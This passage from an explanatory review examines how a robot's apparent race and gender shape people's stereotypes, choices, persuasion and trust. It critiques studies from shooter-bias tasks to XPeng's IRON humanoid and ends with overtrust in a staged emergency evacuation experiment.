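Some of the evidence favours the brown-robot explanation. The roughly 100 people who saw NAO, the robot from the earlier studies, showed no significant bias (p = 0.70). They even held fire 3 milliseconds faster on the dark NAO than on the light one. Experiment B is a good reason to test the idea properly, but it isn't yet strong enough evidence to base a product range on.

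Adding a colour had a clearer effect on the races people named. In Experiment A, 86% assigned the robots a race, and 47% called the dark NAO black or African American. In Experiment B, 75% assigned a race, and only 28% called the dark NAO black, while another 22% called it Latino or Hispanic. The share who called the light robot white hardly changed, from 65% to 66%. So the race people assign to a dark robot seems to depend partly on which other robots they have just seen. A maker that sells a robot in only one colour can't assume that buyers will assign it the same race as participants did in an experiment with two colours.

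Addison and colleagues had hoped to test whether the bias grows as a robot looks more human, but participants rated all three models about equally human-like, so the experiments left that question unanswered.

### Choosing a robot for a job

Jiangen He, Wanqi Zhang and Jessica Barfield studied what colour of robot people choose for a particular job. Real buyers make this decision, so the study is much closer to what a robot's owner does than a shooting game is.

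In the first of two experiments in *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026), 421 people chose a robot for a construction site, a hospital, home tutoring and a sports field. The participants included roughly equal numbers of black, Latino, white and Asian people. The pictures of the workplaces contained no people, and the researchers muted the colours so that participants would not just match the robot to the scene.

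Each line-up had six robots of the same shape. Four had skin tones (light, medium, brown and dark) that the researchers sampled from photographs of faces, and the other two were silver and teal. Each participant saw robots at one of five levels of human-likeness, from a limbless object that couldn't move to a full human outline with jointed limbs.

The table gives the percentage of participants who chose each colour. The last column gives the light robot's share of choices, excluding silver and teal.

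| Job | Light | Medium | Brown | Dark | Silver | Teal | Light, among skin tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 8.8 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 29.5 | 19 |
| Hospital | 27.9 | 15.0 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 21.5 | 23.6 | 51 |
| Tutoring | 23.5 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 | 30.6 | 52 |
| Sports | 8.1 | 8.1 | 15.2 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 24.2 | 16 |

The robot's job made a large difference to which skin tone people chose. Of the people who picked a skin tone, 19% chose the light robot for construction and 51% chose it for the hospital. The dark robot's share fell from 40% for construction to 8% for the hospital.

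He and colleagues report this difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. For construction, 8.8% of people chose the light robot and 38.7% chose another skin tone, so the odds were 8.8 ÷ 38.7, or 0.23. For the hospital, they were 27.9 ÷ 26.9, or 1.04. Dividing 1.04 by 0.23 gives an odds ratio of about 4.5, close to the 4.43 from the researchers' statistical model. But among people who chose a skin tone, the light robot's share rose less than threefold, from 19% to 51%, so readers who take "odds" to mean "chance" will overestimate the change.

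Silver and teal were the most popular colours overall, together making up about half of the choices. Teal came first for construction and tutoring, and silver came first by a narrow margin for sports. But for the hospital, people chose the light robot more often than either. Many people who could have chosen a skin tone preferred a robot that looked like a machine, so a company that offers a neutral finish may avoid much of the problem.

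He and colleagues interpret the pattern as racial stereotyping. They cite research on stereotypes that link Latinos with manual labour, Asians with academic ability, black people with athletics and white people with professional jobs, and they match these groups to the brown, medium, dark and light robots respectively. The hospital and sports results fit this interpretation, but the construction and tutoring results fit much less well. If people had followed these stereotypes, they should have favoured the brown robot for construction, but more of them chose the dark one. They should have favoured the medium robot for tutoring, but it got 9.3% against 23.5% for the light one. The choices follow a simpler gradient, with darker robots preferred for outdoor physical work and lighter ones for indoor work with patients and pupils.

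That gradient could still come from race, since many societies rank people by how dark their skin is. It could also come from people associating colour with dirt, strength or hygiene, as they do with overalls and hospital walls.

The differences between participants make the results even harder to interpret in terms of race. White participants were the least likely to choose the light robot for the hospital (17%), while Asian and Latino participants were the most likely (38% and 36%). Black participants were the most likely to choose the dark robot for construction (32%), followed by white participants (27%). People weren't just choosing robots that looked like themselves, and the preference for light robots didn't come mainly from white participants.

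### What human-likeness and pictures of workers added

If people see robots as having a race, the effect of colour should grow as the robots look more human, because people have little reason to assign a race to a limbless box. He and colleagues predicted this but did not find it. In their charts, the light robot's share of choices for the hospital peaked at about 42% at the middle level of human-likeness, and much of their discussion relies on that peak. But in their statistical model for the first experiment, they tested only whether human-likeness changed people's choices overall, and found no significant effect. They did not test whether human-likeness changed the effect of the job.

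Their second experiment came closer to the right test. The researchers gave 617 new participants the same choices, but each workplace picture now included a human professional. Two of the four pictures matched a stereotype, such as a Latino construction worker or a white hospital professional, and the other two went against one, such as a white construction worker. The researchers counted how often people chose the robot whose skin tone matched that of the person in the picture.

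People chose the matching robot more often after seeing a stereotypical picture (odds ratio 5.93). The robots' human-likeness did not alter this effect (interaction odds ratio 1.01, where 1 means no difference).

The odds ratio of 5.93 compares choices made after stereotypical and counter-stereotypical pictures, and the same participants saw both kinds. News coverage wrongly reported it as meaning that people were nearly six times more likely to choose the matching robot than people in the first experiment. *Why That Robot*, a follow-up paper (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026), gives the underlying percentages. People chose the matching colour 19.2% of the time after a stereotypical picture and 6.9% after a counter-stereotypical one, or 2.8 times as often. The odds ratio from these raw percentages is about 3.2. The model's higher figure is an estimate for an individual participant after allowing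 for people's differing tastes, and such estimates are usually larger.

Even a factor of 2.8 overstates the pictures' effect, because the colours that matched the stereotypes were already popular for those jobs when the pictures had nobody in them. In that first experiment, the brown robot for construction, the light one for the hospital, the medium one for tutoring and the dark one for sports received an average of 17% of choices. The colours that would later match the counter-stereotypical pictures received about 8% (or 7%, since the two papers describe some of those pictures differently). Adding people therefore widened the gap from 9 or 10 percentage points to 12. Slightly fewer people chose any skin tone in the second experiment, which may make the effect look a little smaller than it was. Still, most of the gap seems to reflect which colours people already thought suited each job.

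### The reasons people gave

The researchers also asked participants to explain each choice and received 4,146 written answers. Two of the researchers coded a small sample by hand, and a language model then sorted the full set into categories. In a test sample of 100 answers, the model's categories matched those the researchers had agreed on 83% of the time.

About 52% of the answers were about function. For example, people said that a dark robot would hide dirt on a building site, or that a light one would look clean in a hospital. Another 22% were about feelings, such as whether the robot seemed calm or friendly, and 14.5% reflected personal taste or a random pick. Only 48 answers, or 1.2%, mentioned identity or a social group. In one of these, a participant said they chose a dark robot for sports because most athletes are black.

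The researchers suspect that many of the functional answers are rationalisations, in which a stereotype drives the choice and the person then thinks of a practical reason. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the fit between choices and stereotypes and did not directly measure what participants were thinking. Their suspicion has some support, because the pictures of workers changed which robots people chose but barely changed the kinds of reasons people gave.

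These answers also make sense if taken literally. Dark surfaces hide some kinds of dirt, and hospitals have long used white because stains show on it. After seeing a Latino worker, one participant chose the brown robot for construction, but called it orange and said that workers would spot it easily. That person may not have seen the colour as a skin colour. Bartneck, whose work started the debate, made a related point when he told Scientific American that "nobody cares about the color of your washing machine."

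An ordinary object, such as a washing machine or a tool chest, would make a good control. If people chose dark tool chests for building sites and light ones for hospitals as strongly as they chose dark and light robots, race would not be needed to explain the choice. The study by He and colleagues did not include such a comparison.

One sign that a more human body does bring race to mind is how people justified their choices. The share who said that a robot should look neutral, or shouldn't have a human skin tone, rose from 2.5% for the least human-like robots to 10.6% for the most human-like. Human-likeness made more people uneasy about choosing a skin tone, even though it may not have strengthened the stereotyped choices.

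Other surveys have found that people associate colours with traits, though again it is hard to tell whether they are responding to race or only to colour. In Barfield's *Discrimination and Stereotypical Responses to Robots as a Function of Robot Colorization* (2021), 175 people judged how society would view robots in eight colours. They thought that society would discriminate more against a black or rainbow-coloured robot than a white one, and that the black robot was stronger than the white or yellow one. Rainbow colouring doesn't correspond to any race, so participants must have drawn on other social meanings of colour as well. They were also predicting other people's prejudice, which they may not have shared.

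Jeannice Louine, David May and colleagues surveyed 504 adults for *Are Black Robots Like Black People* (2018). Pacific Standard's *Racism May Extend to Robots* quotes their conclusion that people "appeared to be more fearful of black robots just because they were black". Fear is more closely related to trust than a choice of colour is, but this study also relied on an online questionnaire.

### Comments about androids

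The studies discussed so far changed the colour of robots that were clearly not human. Androids, which have lifelike faces and hair, give much stronger racial cues because makers often model them on particular individuals. Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018), in *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, examined YouTube comments about three androids. Bina48 resembles a black woman, Yangyang an Asian woman and Nadine a white woman.

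The researchers collected every comment on one video of each android and kept 328 after removing duplicates, irrelevant remarks and comments in other languages. Assistants who did not know the hypothesis marked a comment as dehumanising if it treated the robot as a sexual object, used a racial stereotype, or was abusive or violent. They marked 42% of the comments on Bina48 as dehumanising, 36% on Yangyang and 18% on Nadine. Comments on Bina48 were also more hostile in tone than those on Nadine, while comments on Yangyang and Nadine were about equally hostile.

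Nobody had asked these commenters about race or put them in an experiment, so the priming objection doesn't apply. Because their comments contain racial stereotypes, they are some of the most direct evidence that people apply such stereotypes to robots.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. There was only one android of each apparent race, and the three differed in face, movement, speech and video. Commenters may have been nastier about Bina48 than Nadine because it was eerier. The definition of a dehumanising comment also included racial stereotyping, which commenters probably directed less often at a robot that looked white. That would produce part of the gap even if sexual and violent remarks were equally common for all three.

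For comparison, Strait and colleagues collected comments on videos of three famous women: Beyoncé Knowles, Cameron Diaz and the model Liu Wen. Dehumanising comments made up 11%, 13% and 17% of the total respectively, a smaller share than for the matching android in each case. People seem to feel freer to abuse a robot than a person. However, celebrities also attract fans, and the researchers say the comparison needs repeating with women who aren't famous.

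### The case against racial stereotyping

In *A Kind Apart* (2022), Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban tested whether a humanoid robot's light or dark skin tone, or its stereotypically male or female traits, led people to apply human stereotypes to it. Scientific American reports that these cues had "scant influence". People did stereotype the robot, but as a nonhuman agent.

Results could differ so much between studies because the situation affects whether people think of a robot mainly as a machine or as having a race. A person may see that a robot has a dark shell, and be able to name a race for it if asked, but still think of it mainly as a machine. When a gun is involved and people have less than a second to decide, they may make a racial association that they would not make with time to think. A face with eyelashes and a wig may also prompt that association.

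Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist who observes how people interact with robots in Europe and Asia, told Scientific American that race has not emerged as a significant factor in his fieldwork. He objects to treating American findings as universal. Bartneck and colleagues, Addison and colleagues, and He and colleagues all recruited people in the United States, used American racial categories, and tested stereotypes that have a particular American history. A study in Lyon or Osaka might need different categories, and might find that a robot's colour has no racial meaning there.

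Obadia is right that nobody has shown that these results generalise to other settings, but his not seeing a racial difference in the field is weak evidence that there isn't one. An observer in a shopping centre can't detect a delay of 6 milliseconds. Most robots are also white or metallic, so a fieldworker has few chances to compare how people treat robots of different colours.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who co-wrote the 2018 shooting study, also separates its two findings. In *Do robots have race*, he writes that people were willing to identify robots by race when asked, and treats their behaviour in the shooting task as a further result that holds at least for that task. Later evidence supports the first finding better than the second. Majorities of 75% to over 90% named a race in every sample that researchers asked, while the behavioural bias has shrunk or vanished as experimenters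 changed the design.

### Reliance on a physical robot

None of these studies measured whether the race people see in a robot makes them trust it less or rely on it less. Participants shot at pictures, rated videos, chose from line-ups and wrote comments, and they had nothing to lose if the robot failed. The results also don't easily predict trust, because the same stereotype can have opposite effects in different tasks. Someone who thinks a dark robot is stronger might trust it more with a heavy load and less with a frightened patient.

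No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have filled this gap. The closest is Barfield's *Evaluating Biases for Robots Presenting with Perceived National Identities* (2026), in which American participants watched a robot that spoke to them as an American, a Mexican or a Chinese robot. They clearly favoured the American one, with mixed results for the other two, but this preference does not show that they would be more likely to follow its advice. The robot conveyed its nationality through what it said and how it said it, so national or ethnic bias can arise without a coloured shell.

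One reason for the gap may be how other researchers received the early work. Bartneck told Ackerman that the 2018 paper was 5,000 words long and that its nine reviewers wrote about 6,000 words in response, mostly about its terminology. The conference then turned down his proposals for a public discussion. He worried that such treatment would put others off the subject. Practical obstacles also matter, since recolouring a picture is much cheaper than building several robots.

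A suitable experiment would use one robot with interchangeable shells, in several skin tones and at least one colour that no human has. Participants would do a task with the robot in which they would lose something if it made mistakes. The researchers would record when people followed its advice, how often they checked its work and how soon they stepped in after an error. They would ask about race only at the end. If the effect were as small as the delay in Addison and colleagues' Experiment A, a few dozen participants would be too few to detect it.

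## What a robot's apparent gender changes

A robot's apparent gender is easier to change than its apparent race, because a new voice or name can be enough. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on apparent gender, most with physical robots. People tend to apply gender stereotypes when they judge what a robot is like and which jobs suit it. But a robot's apparent gender seldom changes how much people like it, and results conflict on whether it affects trust and which gender people trust more.

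### The cues, and why many robots seem male

*Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2023) reviewed 35 papers from 2005 to 2021, with 3,902 participants in all. It included only experiments that gave the same humanoid model at least two genders, so other differences between robots couldn't explain the results. The table shows which cues the experimenters used. Many combined several, most often a voice and a name.

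| Cue | Studies | Typical male and female versions |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 28 | pitch of about 110 Hz; about 210 Hz |
| Name | 16 | Nero; Nera |
| Facial features | 6 | thicker eyebrows; redder lips and rosier cheeks |
| Clothes | 3 | bow tie; ribbon |
| Colour | 3 | blue; pink |
| Hair | 2 | short; long |
| Body shape | 2 | straight waist and full-width shoulders; narrow waist and shoulders |
| Pronouns | 1 | "he"; "she" |

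Small cues can change a robot's apparent gender. Rea and colleagues called a NAO robot Taylor, a neutral name, and changed how masculine or feminine it seemed by referring to it as "he" or "she". A robot's job can also suggest a gender, as Grassini, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) note in *The Influence of Gendered Physical Attributes and Personality Traits on Robot Perception*. According to Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender*, people may see the same robot, Pepper, as a boy in Japan and a woman in the West, partly because its maker marketed it differently.

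Robots without obvious gender cues often seem male. In an experiment by Jung and colleagues, participants rated a robot with no gendered clothing as more male than the same robot in a man's hat. Paetzel and colleagues designed a neutral face for the robot head Furhat, but its gender ratings didn't differ significantly from the male face's. In another experiment that Perugia and Lisy reviewed, 73% of participants misidentified the gender of a robot with a muted female voice, and 70% gave it a male name.

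Grassini and colleagues suggest that people see robots as male partly because men dominate technology development and people have long associated physical strength and computing power with men. None of these experiments tested that explanation. The robots' shape may also contribute, since a hard, hairless body with square shoulders looks more like a stereotypical man than a stereotypical woman. As with race, some people may name a gender only because a researcher asks for one. Perugia and Lisy also point out that the midpoint of a scale from "male" to "female" could mean neither or both.

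Only 19 of the 35 papers included a statistical check that participants perceived the robot's gender as the experimenters intended. In one study that passed, by Ghazali and colleagues, the "male" robot averaged 5.50 and the "female" one 6.07 on a seven-point scale from masculine to feminine, so participants saw both as feminine. Seaborn and colleagues, who reviewed research on virtual characters as well as robots, found that a third of studies varied gender without measuring how people perceived it. When such a study finds no effect, participants may not have perceived the intended difference in gender.

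### How often gender made a difference

The experiments that Perugia and Lisy reviewed measured 132 outcomes. The robot's gender by itself significantly changed 22 of them (17%). About six or seven would probably have reached significance by chance alone, so some of the 22 effects are likely to be real. Most of the 22 were effects on stereotypes. Gender by itself did not significantly change any of the 15 measures of liking, 10 of competence, 8 of acceptance or 3 of credibility.

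These null results rule out large effects better than small ones. The average paper had about 111 participants. A study that splits that many people into two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

Another 32 outcomes depended on the robot's gender in combination with something else, which for half of them was the participant's own gender. Children generally smiled and played more with a robot of their own gender. Some studies found that adults responded better to a robot of their own gender, but others found the reverse.

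### Stereotypes and suitable jobs

People tend to associate women with traits psychologists call communal, such as warmth and helpfulness, and men with traits they call agentic, such as decisiveness and self-confidence. Friederike Eyssel and Frank Hegel tested whether people do the same with robots by showing 60 participants pictures of the robot Flobi with either long hair and well-defined lips or short hair and less defined lips. Participants attributed more communal traits to the female version and more agentic traits to the male one. They also judged each version better suited to jobs that people stereotypically associate with its gender.

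Bernotat and colleagues later ran two studies, with 83 and 107 people, using drawings of a robot that differed only in waist and shoulder width. Participants in both studies thought the female shape was better suited to stereotypically female tasks, but the male shape had no significant advantage for stereotypically male tasks.

Grassini and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry. They used an image generator to make pictures of a masculine and a feminine robot, which an earlier group had rated as equally human-like. Each of the 314 people in the analysis saw one picture, either alone or with a description of the robot as decisive and self-confident or as gentle and understanding. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how suitable the robot was for each of ten tasks. The masculine tasks were navigating a route, repairing a bike, steering a car, performing surgery and guarding a home. The feminine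 tasks were caring for a child, looking after elderly people, keeping house, preparing meals and providing therapy.

The masculine-looking robot scored 4.78 for masculine tasks and the feminine-looking one 4.29, while both scored 4.06 for feminine tasks. The traits in a robot's description mattered about as much as its body. For masculine tasks, a robot described with stereotypically masculine traits scored 4.76 and one described with feminine traits scored 4.33. For feminine tasks, the traits made no significant difference.

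The asymmetry may have arisen because the masculine tasks were mostly mechanical, while the feminine ones mostly involved looking after people. Participants may have doubted that any robot could give therapy or raise a child. Grassini and colleagues also point to earlier work in which a feminine robot had an advantage for feminine tasks only if it looked highly human-like. Neither of their robots did. The pictures also differed in more than gender. For example, the masculine robot's broad shoulders might make it look better at guarding a home, but probably not at finding a route.

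Weaker gender cues may not bring stereotypes to mind. In *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026), 359 people rated masculine, feminine and neutral computer-generated faces. The faces' gender by itself made no significant difference to how communal or agentic they seemed. The faces were avatars, not robots, but the result suggests that a slight change to a face may be less likely to evoke stereotypes than long hair or a narrow waist. *The design of neutrality* also describes a study by Nomura and Suzuki in which people with stronger gender stereotypes were more likely to associate female-looking robots with caring and customer service. Nurses and counsellors relied less on such expectations, perhaps because they knew what the work required.

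### Liking and trust

People can think a feminine robot is unsuited to repairing a bike and still like and trust it. In the experiment by Grassini and colleagues, people rated the feminine robot slightly more likeable (3.48 against 3.35 out of 5), but the difference was not quite significant. The robot's gender had no detectable effect on a combined measure of whether people would trust it, enjoy interacting with it and accept its help.

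A robot's apparent gender may have more effect on how much people like it when it does something unwelcome. Jackson and colleagues showed 118 people videos of a NAO robot refusing a morally questionable request. Male participants liked male robots that refused forcefully, but not female robots that did the same. This resembles the way some people resent assertive women. An average over all situations could hide this difference.

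Studies disagree on whether a robot's apparent gender affects trust, and in which direction. Bernotat and colleagues found that participants reported more trust in a female-shaped robot than in a male-shaped one. This was true of both affective trust, which rests on feelings about the robot's goodwill, and cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of its ability. The researchers had expected participants to report more cognitive trust in the male-shaped robot. Law and colleagues found that people trusted a female robot less than a male one. Neuteboom and de Graaf found that gender had no effect on perceived trustworthiness, whether the robot's task was analytical or social.

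In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments on household robots, a robot's apparent gender also made no difference to trust. The humanoids looked male, female or neutral, The Debrief reports. If people trusted robots according to stereotypes about who looks after children, the female robot should have had an advantage when the researchers asked about child care. People did trust a robot without a human shape less, so the questions could detect at least some effect of appearance.

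The main recent evidence for a gender effect on trust is Zhu, Su and Zheng's *Gendered anthropomorphism in human–robot interaction* (2025), which tested whether a robot partner's gender affects people's motivation to take on hard work. In the first of two studies, 169 Chinese students imagined being technicians who could accept or decline an urgent, difficult job. Their partner would be a very human-like robot, pictured as either Erica or Eric. On a nine-point scale, willingness to take the job averaged 6.31 among students shown Erica and 5.41 among those shown Eric.

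In the second study, students worked through 20 hard visual reasoning questions while a picture of Erica or Eric appeared beside written suggestions for the answers. Before starting, they rated their willingness to do the task, which averaged 6.83 with Erica and 6.09 with Eric. After the task, they rated Erica as more trustworthy (6.77 against 5.97), but not significantly more capable or attractive. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the female robot motivated people more because they trusted it more.

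The design can't support that conclusion. In both studies, each version of the robot went to a different classroom, so the difference could have come from the classes. One might have been keener, or more used to hard tests. The students also rated trust after the task and willingness before it, which makes it hard to argue that trust caused willingness. The paper also reports a total of 130 participants in the second study but groups of 75 and 85, which add up to 160.

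The main outcome of the second study, which Zhu and colleagues call behavioural, was still a rating. Students answered 20 questions with suggestions from a robot, and there was a reward for the top tenth of performers. This setup could have shown how often they followed Erica's suggestions compared with Eric's, especially when the suggestions were wrong, but the paper reports no performance data.

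### Persuasion

Some experimenters have measured whether people do what a robot asks. Siegel and colleagues had 134 people meet the robot Nexi, which explained its hardware and software and then asked for a donation. People gave more when it had a female voice, and the difference was greater for men, who also rated the female version as more trustworthy. Makenova and colleagues also found that people donated more to a female robot, but their study had only 36 participants. You and Lin ran a third study with a similar design. Perugia and Lisy list no overall gender effect for it, although men in the study found the female robot more credible.

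A female robot can be less persuasive than a male one. Powers and Kiesler showed 98 people a video of a robot giving health advice. Everyone who saw a childlike male robot said they would follow the advice, as did 91% of those who saw an adult-like male or a childlike female one. Only 50% of those who saw an adult-like female robot said they would. People may respond differently to voices without a body. Reina and colleagues cite a study by Goodman and Mayhorn in which people trusted female voice assistants more than male ones for medication instructions.

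Lavi Peng, Anna Mattila and Amit Sharma of Penn State tested whether customers' sense of power, or how able they feel to influence others and their surroundings, affects how they respond to a robot waiter. Neuroscience News' *Robot Gender and Design Influence Customer Choices* summarises the two studies in their paper, *Gendered robots and persuasion*. In the first, 239 people online rated their sense of power, then imagined a robot recommending a breakfast burrito in a restaurant they had never visited. The robot was grey to suggest a man or pink to suggest a woman.

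In a study by Peng and colleagues, women who felt they had little power found the grey robot more persuasive and were more willing to accept its recommendation. The robot's apparent gender made no such difference for men who felt the same way, or for men or women who felt powerful. The researchers suggest that people who feel powerful rely more on their own judgement and less on social expectations.

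The robots differed only in colour, so other design differences cannot explain the result, but its meaning is still uncertain. The women may have been responding to a male robot, or they may have taken a pink one less seriously. You and Lin also used grey for their gender-neutral robot, and many ordinary machines are grey. The effect appeared in only one subgroup of a fairly small sample, so it needs to be replicated before a hotel acts on the researchers' suggestion that male robots could help sell room upgrades.

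In the second study, 156 American students met a Servi, a wheeled serving robot whose iPad showed a male or female face. Both faces were "cute", with big eyes and rounded features. The students then judged the robot's recommendation of avocado toast in a computer-based scenario. Men and women responded similarly to both versions, and Peng and colleagues concluded that cuteness can reduce the effect of gender.

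Cuteness may have this effect, but the second study also changed the robot, the food and the kind of participant. The researchers chose students because earlier work treats them as having little power. But students can still feel powerful, and the first study found an effect only in women who did not feel powerful. A firmer test would show cute and plain versions of the same robot to women with a low sense of power.

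### Persuasion without trust

A robot's apparent gender makes the robot more persuasive if it makes people more likely to do what the robot suggests. It increases trust if it makes people more confident that the robot will serve their goals when they have something to lose. Either effect can occur with or without the other.

Suppose a woman orders the burrito a robot recommends because she finds it awkward to turn down a robot that seems male. The robot has persuaded her, but she may have no idea whether its recommendations are any good. If she has a nut allergy, asks the robot whether the burrito is safe, and eats it without checking with the kitchen, she is trusting the robot with her safety. To find out whether gender affects trust, researchers would need to vary the robot's apparent gender and record whether customers check with the kitchen.

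There is some evidence that a robot's apparent gender can make it more persuasive in particular combinations of robot, person and request. The evidence doesn't support the idea that either gender makes people trust robots more in general, because female robots attracted larger donations while male ones did better at recommending a burrito or giving health advice. These results fit better with the idea that people apply different social expectations to requests for charity and to advice.

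Trust may still explain part of the persuasion. The men who gave more to Siegel and colleagues' female robot also said they trusted it more, but it's unclear from the experiment whether they gave because they trusted it or rated it well because they had enjoyed the encounter. A donor loses only the money given, and none of these experiments tested whether a robot's gender changes how much people rely on it when a mistake could hurt them.

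### XPeng's IRON

XPeng, the Chinese carmaker, presented a new version of its humanoid robot IRON in Guangzhou on 5 November 2025. The robot on stage had the proportions of a slim woman, according to Digitec, a Swiss retailer that also publishes technology news. It had a rounded display instead of a face, so it seemed female mainly because of its body and its walk, which imitated a catwalk model's.

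XPeng presented the robot with a female body, but chief executive He Xiaopeng said that customers would be able to choose its gender and body type, as Hüseynzadə (2025) reports in *Xpeng introduces humanoid robot called "Iron"*. BGR's *Xpeng Debuts Humanoid Robot With Synthetic Skin, Custom Body* lists chubby, athletic, tall and short bodies and a choice of hairstyles. XPeng said the robot's synthetic skin should make it feel "warmer and more intimate".

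In its announcement *XPENG Shares Achievements in Physical AI Emergence* (2025), XPENG called its approach "extreme anthropomorphism". The company argued that a very human-like robot would be easier to sell, to adapt to new tasks and to train, because suitable data would be easier to get. These reasons apply equally to male and female bodies. XPENG praised the "catwalk-like graceful gait" of its robot IRON and mentioned custom body shapes, but did not mention gender.

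Many early reactions to XPeng's IRON robot were about its body. BGR's reporter thought it had "arguably more curves than a robot needs" and questioned the need for a female version. The Autopian, a car website, made fun of its breasts. Other viewers suspected that a person was inside, so XPeng cut open the robot's leg on stage to show the machinery (Jungco, 2025, *XPENG Cuts Open IRON Robot on Stage*). Journalists and online commenters are not a sample of future customers, and their remarks are weak evidence of whether people would take the robot's advice.

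IRON will start in service jobs, so the research on service robots is especially relevant to it. XPeng launched a production line in September 2026, and Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports that the robots will receive customers, introduce vehicles and guide visitors at the company's own sites. Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026) reports that mass production is set to start in January 2027, with a trial in XPeng's Chinese stores in the first quarter. He Xiaopeng still argues that a working robot "must be highly humanoid" in form, posture and behaviour to fit into people's lives.

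A female IRON might do well as a receptionist. Bernotat and colleagues varied the same cue, body shape, in drawings of robots, and people thought the female version better suited to stereotypically female work. A newer study by Seo, cited in Perugia and Lisy's review, found that people were more satisfied with a female service robot than a male one. Customers may also be more forgiving of a female robot's mistakes. In a simulated shop, Ye and colleagues found that people judged male robots more harshly for mistakes than female ones, particularly when the robots looked more human-like, as described by Reina and colleagues.

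When IRON introduces cars, however, some visitors might think a female version slightly less suited to answering technical questions. Grassini and colleagues' participants preferred the masculine robot for tasks that included steering a car and repairing a bike. The difference was half a point on a seven-point scale, and participants were rating pictures of robots they had never seen at work. A few good or bad answers about battery range could easily affect visitors' opinions more than the robot's apparent gender.

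XPeng could test this in its stores by alternating male and female bodies for IRON, with the same software, and recording how often customers check the robot's answers with a human salesperson. Sales figures alone would show which body was more persuasive, but not whether customers trusted what the robot told them.

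## When people follow a robot they should not

In several experiments, people followed robots that had just made obvious mistakes or were giving random advice. Some of these robots looked nothing like a person, so people can rely too much on a robot even when it isn't human-like. When researchers varied how human-like an unreliable robot was, the rate at which people followed it changed only slightly.

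### Reasons to follow a bad robot

Suppose a fire alarm goes off in a hotel, and a robot in the corridor points a guest away from the stairs she came up. She follows it into a dead end. She has relied on the robot more than it deserved, but she could have had any of these reasons:

- Misplaced trust: she believes that the robot knows the building better than it does.
- Obedience: she thinks the hotel's managers want guests to go where the robot points. In a laboratory, a participant may think the same about the experimenter.
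- Politeness: she finds it awkward to ignore a machine that is addressing her.
- Reasonable reliance: she has seconds to decide and can't see the fire, and an emergency robot is more likely than she is to know where it is.

A researcher who records only where a guest goes can't tell whether she follows the robot out of trust or for another reason, such as politeness. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, accept this limit and treat people's use of a robot beyond its capabilities as a stand-in for overtrust. They add that some people may follow a robot to share the blame if things go wrong. The reason matters for preventing accidents, because telling the guest how often the robot fails might correct misplaced trust but would do less if she follows out of politeness.

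Experiments can partly separate the reasons people follow a robot they should not. Obedience to an experimenter should disappear when people don't know they are in an experiment. Politeness should weaken when the robot doesn't speak or when going along with it is dangerous. Reasonable reliance should end once people can see that the robot is wrong.

Time pressure makes it hard to say whether following a robot is reasonable, because someone who waits to check a guide's record may lose the time needed to escape. In an emergency, people are often confused and need someone to take the lead, as Wagner notes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*. Some people were still at their desks six hours after the 1993 evacuation of the World Trade Center began. Human guidance can be wrong too. During the 2001 attack, announcements there directed people back to their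 desks.

### The staged fire

Alan Wagner, who wrote that review, also worked on the best-known experiment on overtrust. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after watching it fail. Of the 42 volunteers, mostly college students, 26 took part in the main experiment.

In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 26 volunteers each followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and for half of the volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The volunteers then completed a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

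When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had red lights on and was pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. They could have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs, but all 26 followed the robot. Paul Robinette, who led the study, had expected people to ignore the robot if they had seen it fail.

Only 13 people were in that position, so the true rate could be somewhat below 100%. If it were 80%, all 13 would still follow the robot in about one experiment out of 18 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

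The follow-up tests were smaller still. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. Computerworld reports that five people who saw this still followed it during the fire. In another test, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture piled up inside. Two people followed its directions and two stayed beside it, and these four were most of the participants. The researchers could stop some people from following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself.

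The main experiment doesn't clearly show overtrust, because following the robot wasn't obviously a mistake. There was smoke in the hallway the volunteers had come through, and the robot was pointing to a real exit. A sensible person might have tried that exit even without much trust in the robot. The dark room is better evidence because people could see that the robot's directions were bad. But only two people clearly followed those directions, and the two who stayed where they were may have been waiting for better ones.

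### Authority and a fire that wasn't real

Robinette and colleagues suggested that the robot had become an authority figure, whom people are more willing to obey under pressure. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that several volunteers said the robot's sign, which lit up during the evacuation, had made it seem more legitimate, which fits this idea. The security expert Bruce Schneier wondered whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or a panicky student, and how robots that looked different would compare (Schneier (2016), in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*). We can't answer these questions from the experiment, because it used only one robot and no human guide.

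*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, lists more ordinary explanations that the researchers considered. The volunteers may have followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought they had to in order to complete the experiment. They may also have known that they weren't in real danger, in which case they were trusting the university to keep them safe and the robot's reliability hardly mattered.

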